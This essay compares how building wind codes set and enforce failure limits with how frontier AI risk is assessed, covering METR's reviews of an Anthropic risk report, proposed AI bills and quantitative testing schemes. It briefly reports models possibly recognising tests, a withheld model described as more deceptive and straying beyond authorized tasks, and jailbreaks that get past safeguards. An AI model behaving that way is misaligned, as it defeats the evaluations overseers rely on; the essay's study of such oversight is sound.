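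Much therefore depends on expert judgment. Few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons well enough to give meaningful numbers. Skilled general forecasters might help, though nobody knows how well they would do on such technical questions. Some researchers use AI models as simulated experts. This is cheap, and the models' answers can correlate well with people's, but it makes the assessment partly circular because the models are similar to the systems being assessed.

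### An outside check of a developer's estimate

The best recent test of such an estimate concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers misaligned models, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. A forum post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, notes that the report's treatment of misalignment is the most formal of the three.

That section gives the likelihood of its main claims in words. For example, it rates severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and is undetected by Anthropic as "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this rating, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, but each on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they couldn't all be wrong for the same reason. According to the report, however, models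 may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken more than one line of evidence at once. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which is an example of the circularity that worried Jackson and colleagues.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

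The last criticism is the most serious for anyone who wants to enforce a numerical limit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and an assessment would give a result of "low" 99% of the time if the risk is low and 90% of the time if it is high. A "low" result then reduces the chance that the risk is high only from 10% to about 9%.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider with only the public report would probably have been too reassured.

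Their main reason for agreeing with Anthropic also will not hold for long. It is like calling a weak building safe because the winds around it are light, though they get stronger every few months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more of the company's private data, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

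## What makes a building code's number binding, and does AI have an equivalent?

When METR suspected that Anthropic's models had already passed one of the company's warning thresholds, it could only publish its view. A city building department that finds a beam too weak can refuse a permit, which makes it illegal to put up the building. The American load standard has no such power by itself and depends on a chain of people and governments, any of whom can fail.

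### From the committee to the building site

A committee of about 50 voting members decides what goes into ASCE 7, the load standard, and publishes a new edition every six years. Ronald Hamburger, who chaired the committee for the 2022 edition, said the standard is "not actually binding until adopted by a building code" (Cardno, 2022, *ASCE 7-22 wind load standard adds tornado chapter*).

Wind loads usually become law through the International Building Code, a model code that takes its loads from ASCE 7. Its publisher, the International Code Council, revises its codes every three years after hearings and public comment, according to *Building Resilience*, a report for the US Congress (Horn and Lee, 2023). States, counties and cities then enact the code, often with changes. Hamburger gives the example of a town in Idaho that drops the tsunami rules because it is nowhere near the coast. Some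 states also let cities or counties weaken the code when people object to the cost, which is harder to defend.

Local governments also enforce the code. A licensed engineer takes responsibility for the design, and officials review the plans before they issue a permit. Inspectors visit the site during construction, and the owner needs a certificate before anyone moves in. A negligent engineer can lose their license.

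Enforcement can matter as much as the number in the code. In 1992 South Florida had one of the strongest codes in the country, but Dade County failed to enforce it. Horn and Lee cite an estimate that this failure accounted for a quarter of the $16 billion in insured losses from Hurricane Andrew. In 2010 an earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy as one in Haiti, yet it killed fewer than 800 people, compared with an estimated 220,000 in Haiti. Experts attribute much of the difference in deaths to Chile's strong, well-enforced codes, though the ground and the shaking also differed.

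Many American communities have not adopted the latest rules. *Building Code Adoption Tracking*, from the federal disaster agency FEMA, reports that in early 2025 only 35% of places prone to natural hazards had current, hazard-resistant codes. These places held 55% of the population. By the third quarter the figures were 21% and 38%, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Fact Sheets Released*. FEMA counts only places that use one of the two latest editions without weakening it, so a town can drop out of the count when a new edition appears, even if its code hasn't changed. The federal government can offer money to places that update their codes, but it can't order them to do so.

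### Errors outside the calculation

Even where officials enforce the code well, the calculated chance of failure leaves out human error, which causes most failures. Love (2011) cites 1976 research by Matousek and Schneider, who attributed 80% to 90% of failures in buildings, bridges and other structures to gross errors. They studied 800 failures from insurers' files and concluded that effective checking would have prevented many of them.

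Suppose the calculation is right about everything except these errors. If errors cause 80% to 90% of failures, the real failure rate is five to ten times the calculated one. The American target of 3 in 100,000 a year for an ordinary structural part would then mean a real rate of 15 to 30 in 100,000. The research is old and insurers' cases may not be typical, so these multiples are only a rough guide.

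Raising the load factor alone can't solve this problem, because a thicker beam gives some protection against bad steel but much less against a designer who forgot to check a whole class of winds.

### The secret repair of Citicorp Center

Citicorp Center, a 59-story tower in Manhattan, opened in 1977. A church owned one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, stood the tower on four nine-story columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Diagonal steel braces behind the walls carried the wind load down to the columns.

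In June 1978 a student phoned LeMessurier to ask about the columns. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the New Yorker article that made the story public, describes how the call led him to check diagonal winds, which strike two faces at once. New York's code required engineers to check only winds that hit a face straight on. He calculated that a diagonal wind would raise the force in half the braces by 40%.

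A few weeks earlier, LeMessurier had learned that his New York office had let the steel contractor bolt the braces together instead of welding them. This was normal practice, but it made the tower much more sensitive to his mistake. As in the Ferrybridge cooling towers, the structure's weight offset part of the wind's pull, and the bolts carried the rest. Suppose the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, leaving the bolts to carry 25. If the pull rises by 40% to 140, the bolts must carry 65, or 160% more. Morgenstern reports the same 160% increase for the tower. The office had also classed the braces as trusses instead of columns, which exempted their joints from a standard safety margin.

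LeMessurier combined New York's weather records with new figures from the Canadian laboratory that had tested a model of the tower. The weakest joint was on the 30th floor, and if it broke, the whole tower would fall. He put the chance of a storm strong enough to break it at 1 in 16 a year. A 410-ton block of concrete on springs, installed to reduce swaying, would cut the chance to 1 in 55, but it needed electricity, which a storm could knock out. Over 50 years, a yearly chance of 1 in 16 becomes a 96% chance of at least one such storm, and 1 in 55 becomes 60%. Today's American target for a sudden failure that spreads widely is less than 1 in a million a year, even in an ordinary building.

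LeMessurier considered saying nothing, but he told his insurers' lawyers, who brought in a second engineer, Leslie Robertson. He told Citicorp on 2 August and ten senior city officials on 8 August. Welders then covered more than 200 joints with two-inch-thick steel plates, working from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. The police, the mayor's emergency office and the Red Cross drew up plans to evacuate the tower and the streets around it.

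The public heard none of this. Citicorp's press release quoted the engineers as saying there was no danger, and the acting building commissioner told reporters that the work was a sensible response to new weather data. A newspaper strike then shut down the city's major papers.

On 1 September, Hurricane Ella was heading for New York. LeMessurier judged that the half-repaired tower could withstand a 200-year storm if the concrete block was working. The hurricane turned out to sea. When the welders finished in October, the tower could withstand a 700-year storm even without the block. The project manager recalled spending $8 million on structural repairs to a building that had cost $175 million.

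Engineers often teach the case as an example of professional honesty, and LeMessurier did risk his career. But it is weaker evidence that the system of checks works. A possibly dangerous design passed the code, the plan review and the inspections. City officials acted only after LeMessurier reported himself, and they then helped hide the risk from the people exposed to it. Robertson admired LeMessurier but told Morgenstern he doubted that every engineer would have done the same.

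### Was the tower ever in danger?

Later studies dispute the calculation behind the repair. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) modeled a similar tower using pressure measurements from a Japanese wind tunnel and found that diagonal winds strained the legs and braces 20% to 30% less than head-on winds did. NIST's *Blown Away* concludes that if the tower was safe in head-on winds, it did not need strengthening, whether its braces were bolted or welded.

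Duthinh's *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads* uses results from the original wind-tunnel tests to explain the disagreement. LeMessurier appears to have treated a diagonal wind as two head-on winds, both at full strength at the same time, which doubles the force in some braces. In a real storm the two peaks don't coincide, and the 2016 American standard counts each load at 75% when they act together. Computers in 1978 could not work out the force in every brace from moment to moment, so LeMessurier had to simplify.

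The studies leave some room for doubt. Park and colleagues modeled a tower standing alone in open country and had no complete blueprints, so they chose the sizes of the steel members themselves. NIST's conclusion also depends on whether the real bolts were strong enough for head-on winds, but the designers had left out a safety margin when choosing them. According to Engineers Ireland, some of LeMessurier's close collaborators said the building had more defects than the New Yorker reported.

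Accounts differ on what the 1 in 16 referred to. Morgenstern gives it as the yearly chance of a storm that could bring the tower down. *‘The Great Miscalculation’ Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis* (Marani, 2025), a review of a new book on the case, gives it as the chance of collapse if diagonal winds exceeded 70 mph while the concrete block had no power. The second reading would make the yearly risk lower, since such winds and a power cut would not coincide every year.

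I think the dispute matters more for how people use LeMessurier's number than for whether his decision was right. A repair costing about 5% of the building's price was a sensible response to a risk as high as the one he calculated with the tools he had. But nobody should quote 1 in 16 as the known chance that a Manhattan skyscraper would have fallen.

### How tornadoes entered the code

The Citicorp designers overlooked a load, but the profession knew about tornado loads and chose to leave them out. Until the 2022 edition of the load standard, only nuclear plants, storm shelters and safe rooms had to allow for tornadoes, according to the International Code Council's *ASCE 7-22 Tornado Loads Briefing* (2023). The briefing puts average annual US deaths at about 92 from tornadoes, 51 from hurricanes and 8 from earthquakes.

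In May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. NIST investigated under a federal law on building disasters and made 16 recommendations, one of which led to the new tornado rules. *Tornado-Resistant Building Design Premieres in ASCE 7-22*, an article in the construction magazine ENR, reports that the committee at first split evenly over the rules. Opponents argued that most buildings would never be hit by a tornado, even in the Midwest and Southeast. NIST's engineers replied that tornadoes killed more Americans each year than hurricanes and earthquakes combined.

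Both arguments were correct, because one was about the risk to a single building and the other about the risk to the whole country. Tornadoes are narrow, so the chance that one hits a given building is tiny, but about 1,200 a year touch down in the United States. In *Reading Between the Contour Lines of the Wind Speed Maps*, Hall and Phelps (2019) extended the national argument by citing averages of 101 tornado deaths and 10 hurricane deaths a year from 2008 to 2017. They asked why the code protected people on the coast better than people inland. That decade included the Joplin tornado, though, and averages over such a short period can exaggerate the difference.

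As a compromise, the committee limited the new tornado rules to buildings in risk categories III and IV, such as large schools and hospitals, east of the Continental Divide. For those buildings, the rules aim for the same chance of structural failure from tornadoes as from other winds. Barns and minor storage buildings are exempt, as are houses, ordinary offices and most other buildings in category II. Woeste and Coffman (2025), in *2024 International Building Code Tornado Loads and Community-Based Implementation*, give the example of a small town's only elementary school, which would be exempt with 200 pupils because schools enter category III only above 250 occupants.

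Buildings covered by the tornado rules don't have to survive the worst tornadoes. Their design speeds run from about 80 to 140 mph, while a storm shelter in the central United States must withstand 250 mph winds. The rules roughly cover tornadoes up to EF2 on a scale from EF0 to EF5, and 97% of tornadoes between 1995 and 2016 were EF2 or weaker. Even in Joplin's EF5 tornado, winds stayed at EF2 or below in 72% of the area it crossed. The committee therefore accepted some risk from the strongest storms, in a published document that anyone can criticize.

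The process was also very slow:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Tornado hits Joplin | May 2011 |
| Work on the new rules begins | 2014 |
| The load standard includes tornadoes | December 2021 |
| The model building code includes them | 2024 edition |
| The slowest states adopt that edition | About 2034 |

The last date follows from Woeste and Coffman's estimate that some states take about ten years to adopt a new edition. Disagreement doesn't explain the whole delay, since ENR's *Tornado Load Standard Advances Toward Inclusion in 2024 Model Building Code* reports that the model code's structural committee backed the rules 14 to 0.

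### Who stands behind an AI threshold?

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four industries, governments define acceptable risk and companies must prove they meet it. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the French limit is ten times stricter. Britain's nuclear regulator can withdraw a plant's license and keep the plant shut until the operator makes a better case for its safety.

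Behrens and Özcan called AI "an inversion" of this arrangement because, in late 2024, companies defined acceptable risk themselves and governments tested only what the companies chose to show them. California and the EU have since made some duties enforceable, but developers still write and revise their own thresholds.

The table compares the American arrangements as they stood in early December 2026:

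| Question | Buildings | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit? | A committee proposes it and a government adopts it | Each developer |
| Who is personally answerable? | A licensed engineer | Nobody with an equivalent license |
| Who checks before use? | Local officials, who can refuse a permit | The developer and assessors it admits |
| Who investigates a disaster? | NIST, in major cases | Mainly the developer and people it invites |
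| When do the rules change? | Every six years for loads, three for the model code | When the developer decides |

Outside assessors have gained much better access to AI companies. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

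This is an improvement on 2024, when, as Behrens and Özcan note, an outside group testing OpenAI's o1 model did not have enough time to finish. Assessors with this access might also catch errors that calculations miss, as METR tried to do from documents alone when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. But unlike bank examiners, who are backed by a government's authority, the AI assessors work under agreements with the companies they assess, and none of them can stop a release.

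A company can still choose to withhold a model. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

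The decision is good evidence that a company can keep to its own standard even when that is expensive. As a safeguard, it has the same weakness as LeMessurier's decision to report himself. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so the public was relying on the company's willingness to act on bad news.

Three proposals in Congress would give the government some of a building department's powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. As of 4 December, none was law.

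- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator would be a bit like a building department without a code to enforce.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, much as a builder needs a permit.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

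### Should governments set the limit?

The best argument for a government limit is that the company choosing the risk also exposes others to it. Behrens and Özcan stress that engineers can't calculate how much risk is acceptable, because that is a judgment about what society should give up for a technology's benefits. They also point out that regulators trusted American banks to manage their own risks before the 2008 financial crisis. A common rule would also spare a careful developer from having to slow down alone.

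Mandatory safety standards can also be cheap. Horn and Lee cite a study that found that the 2015 model codes added about 1% to building costs compared with 1990 standards, and that adopting the latest code could save $11 for every dollar spent. We can't assume the same ratio for AI, but the finding is a reason not to treat every requirement as a heavy burden.

One objection is that a regulator may know too little to do the job. American aviation had strict numerical limits when Boeing withheld critical information about a 737 flight-control system from regulators and pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 then killed more than 300 people. This seems to me a better argument for putting inspectors inside companies than for letting companies regulate themselves, but a government limit could still give false comfort if the developer supplied all the evidence.

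Speed is the harder problem. If a regulator revised its tests every six years, a developer that released a model every two months would release 36 models between revisions. Building codes change slowly even when engineers can see a change coming. *Do the ASCE 7 Wind Speed Maps Include the Effects of Climate…*, from NCSEA, a national body of structural engineers, reports that the next edition of the load standard, ASCE 7-28, is only now getting a chapter on future climate conditions.

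Some of that delay would not carry over to AI. Thousands of local governments have to adopt a building code, whereas one national regulator could deal directly with a handful of AI developers. Regulators can also work case by case. Australia's aviation authority relies less on fixed numbers than its American counterpart and more on each operator's safety case, which Behrens and Özcan say lets it accommodate new technologies such as drones quickly. This approach requires officials with enough expertise to judge every case.

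Different parts of a rule can change at different speeds. American engineers have kept a target reliability index of 3 for ordinary gravity loads since 1980, while their committees have repeatedly redrawn maps and changed load factors. A legislature could likewise fix how much risk it will accept and let a regulator update the tests. But it would need to act before the first disaster, and safety laws have often come after one. Congress passed a dam safety act in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed, and the tornado rules came a decade after the Joplin tornado. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

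## What would an AI safety rule written like a wind code look like?

A wind code starts with a public decision about risk and ends with a pass-or-fail check that an engineer can perform. No AI law works this way yet, but two published proposals come close.

### A certified failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certificate. In Stage One, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system has to work. For a car's automatic emergency brake, ε might cover glare, a scratched camera lens and electronic noise. The authority has to announce both before testing starts. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in return for mobility.

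In Stage Two, the developer tests the system from the outside with a statistical method called RoMA. The developer takes an image that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies within ε of the original, and records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates highest for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, the developer uses the curve to calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ.

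For the brake, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and treat it as a budget to divide among conditions:

total risk ≈ ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + … + ωₖPₖ ≤ δ

P is the chance of failure in a given condition, and ω is how often the car meets that condition. If glare affects 5% of driving hours and the chance of failure in each of those hours is 1 in 100 million, glare uses up half the budget.

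The proposal's best feature is that it separates the value judgement from the measurement. A developer can't quietly choose its own δ, and anyone can repeat the test. A material update to the system requires a new certificate.

The measurement is much weaker. The margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for n images and a chance α of being wrong gives

margin = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

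With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. Shrinking it to one in a billion would take about 2.3 billion billion images. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and present the brake as a proof of concept, not a certified product.

RoMA's assumption that scores follow a bell curve is another problem. They often don't when testers add random typing errors to a language model's input, and the formal guarantee then fails. RoMA still came close in one such test, estimating 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, avoids the assumption by counting successes and failures directly.

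RoMA also leaves out deliberate attacks, so it could not certify a model against misuse by hackers or terrorists.

### What five industries do

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, outline a broader arrangement. Regulators would set the tolerable risk, developers would model the ways their systems could cause harm, and independent experts would audit the models. Regulators would then compare the results with the limit before allowing a system's release. The paper offers this as one option, based on a review of five industries:

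| Industry | Fixed tests | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A plant must withstand listed accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, under worst-case assumptions | Estimates of core damage, radioactive release and harm to the public |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is |
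| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known software flaws | Estimates of yearly losses, from scarce data |
| Finance | Banks must survive set scenarios, such as a severe recession | Estimates of the losses on unusually bad days |
| Submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

Touzet and colleagues conclude that national regulators often require risk modelling, usually in line with international standards, and that every industry combines fixed tests with probabilities. The nuclear industry learned the value of combining them at Three Mile Island in 1979, where equipment failures and human errors interacted in a way that was hard to predict with fixed tests. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, by contrast, doesn't accept probability estimates as grounds for certification,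 because nobody can verify them.

Touzet and colleagues also argue that the probability of the most severe AI harms must be zero, which would require proof rather than estimates. None of the tests in the table proves that a harm has zero probability. An aircraft that can climb after losing one engine can still crash if it loses two. A wind code's fixed check is also based on an accepted chance of failure.

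Proof can still reduce the amount of testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a method for calculating the reduction. If a proof covers all but a millionth of the cases a program will meet, showing that its failure rate is below one in a billion takes 3,000 failure-free runs instead of 3 billion. But developers can't yet prove much about large AI models, which is why Touzet and colleagues want more research on models whose safety can be verified.

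### A draft clause

The following clause is an invented example. No legislature, regulator or company has adopted it.

> In any 12-month period, the probability that a developer's models materially contribute to cyberattacks causing more than $1 billion in damage must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Attacks that share an organiser or exploit the same model flaw count as one event. The developer must show, with 95% confidence, that outside attackers account for no more than half of this limit. Approval expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model or its safeguards change materially.

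| Entry | Draft value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Over $1 billion in cyber damage | Value judgement, using California's figure |
| Consequence category | Lowest of three, with limits 10 times stricter above $10 billion and 100 times stricter above $100 billion | Value judgement |
| Yearly probability | 1 in 1,000 | Value judgement |
| Exposure unit | One developer for one year, including internal use | Evidence that models can cause harm before release |
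| Averaging rule | Combine linked attacks over any 12 months | Value judgement; nobody knows how often attacks are linked |
| Required confidence | 95% | Value judgement |
| Safety margin | Outside attackers may use only half the limit | Nobody can yet say whether half is enough |
| Re-evaluation | 30 June 2027 or a material change | Evidence that developers replace models within months |

The unused half of the limit has to cover errors in the test and any danger the test leaves out, such as an attack by the developer's own agents.

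### From the clause to a pass or a fail

The developer's testers shouldn't have to estimate a yearly probability, just as an engineer doesn't have to when checking a beam. The regulator can use the risk limit to set a simpler test for them, as Koessler and colleagues advise.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts can translate the general limit into a limit for a representative scenario, work out what safeguards would meet it, and compare those with the safeguards in place. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by largely the same team, applies the method to cyberattacks.

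Suppose analysts expect 20 serious attack campaigns a year that use the developer's models, and think 1 in 10 successful campaigns would cause more than $1 billion in damage. Half the limit is 1 in 2,000, so

20 × (chance that a campaign succeeds) × 1/10 = 1/2,000

A campaign may therefore have at most a 1-in-4,000 chance of success.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures nobody has thought of, which are discussed below. For a known type of attack, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert the 1 in 4,000 into a number of tests. Testers divide the attack into stages and start the AI agent from a prepared position at the beginning of each. If the agent fails every time, the result is called a "clean sheet".

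Say the attack has four stages, such as getting into a network and then taking control of it, and a campaign allows 100 attempts in total. Attackers who get into a network can often stay there, so assume that a failed attempt doesn't undo earlier progress. The campaign then succeeds if any four of its attempts do. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four attempts out of 100, so the chance of success is at most

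3,921,225 × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each p is the chance that one attempt gets through that stage. If all four are equal, the limit of 1 in 4,000 allows each to be about 0.283%. A system with that success rate would have just under a 5% chance of failing all of 1,060 attempts, or 265 at each stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that unequal chances don't weaken the result.

The regulator can now write the test without mentioning probability: *run the system, with its safeguards on, 265 times from each of four prepared starting points. If no run completes its stage, the system passes. If any run does, it fails.*

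The developer has to set the number of runs in advance and report all of them. A system right at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so a developer that could secretly repeat the test 14 times would have about an even chance of passing at least once.

The required number of runs depends heavily on how much progress the attacker loses with each failure. If every failure sent the attacker back to the beginning, 19 runs per stage would be enough. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show the same effect in a published test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models, which failed all ten runs at each of four stages. From those results, we can be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the task stays below 1 in 100 for up to 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 attempts if they erase none.

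### When one number is wrong by a factor of ten

The 95% confidence covers only luck in the test runs. It doesn't cover mistakes in the assumptions of 20 campaigns, 100 attempts or a 1-in-10 chance of severe damage. The table shows what happens to a system that only just meets the target if one of these is wrong:

| Mistake | Chance that a campaign succeeds, at most | Yearly risk, at most | Runs per stage needed to correct it |
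|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 265 |
| 200 campaigns a year, not 20 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 200 | 471 |
| 1,000 attempts per campaign, not 100 | 31% | 47% | 2,687 |

Ten times as many campaigns would raise the risk tenfold, to five times the legal limit. The regulator could correct this with 78% more runs, much as a designer can allow for a far rarer wind by making a building moderately stronger.

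If each campaign involved ten times as many attempts, a system that passed the test could have almost an even chance of contributing to a billion-dollar attack within a year. This is because, when success is rare, the chance of getting through four stages grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of attempts.

The rule for linked attacks matters for the same reason. If attackers form two groups that pool their progress, each making 1,000 attempts, the yearly risk is about 6%. If the same 2,000 attempts were split into twenty separate campaigns of 100, the risk would be at most 1 in 2,000.

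Errors of this size are realistic. In the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, nine human experts and a set of simulated AI experts estimated how much AI raises the risk from one type of ransomware attack. In some cases, the human estimate of the increase was more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

Better records would help fill in the missing numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, and that damage estimates vary widely between sources. But as more attackers use AI, it will become harder to know how often they would have succeeded without it.

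The chance of very large losses is especially uncertain. Murray and colleagues describe a method that captures uncertainty about the average loss, but they warn that it probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme events dominate.

### Jailbreaks and unknown failures

The clean-sheet calculation also assumes that the chance of success at each stage never rises above the level in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) could break this assumption, because one that works at the first stage may work at all the others. In the worst case, where a single hidden weakness determines the outcome of every attempt, 1,060 failures would show only that a campaign's chance of success is below about 1 in 350, a limit more than ten times the target.

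A regulator could instead require 12,000 complete simulated campaigns with no successes. That result would support the 1-in-4,000 limit regardless of how the stages were linked, as long as the simulated campaigns resembled real ones. The test could take 1.2 million attempts instead of 1,060, but a large developer could probably manage it, since OpenAI's experiments in July 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents. For a system that relies mainly on safeguards, the longer test seems worth the extra attempts.

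Both tests cover only attacks that somebody thought to simulate. The method from Li and colleagues estimates the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure testers haven't seen. It builds on a classic idea from counting species. If 30 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 sessions, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is roughly 30 in 10,000.

An ordinary confidence limit would mislead a developer who kept checking the results and stopped when they looked good. Li and colleagues' limit holds at every point during testing, so the developer can stop as soon as it falls below a level set in advance. Their limit was tighter than standard alternatives on records of real coding agents.

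The draft clause could require this limit to fall below 1 in 1,000 sessions before release. That would catch common surprises, but a service with a million daily sessions could still have up to 1,000 unfamiliar failures on its first day, and the method doesn't measure how serious they would be. It also assumes that the test sessions represent real use or that the developer can correct for the difference. That correction is hard to make when attackers are looking for unusual weaknesses.
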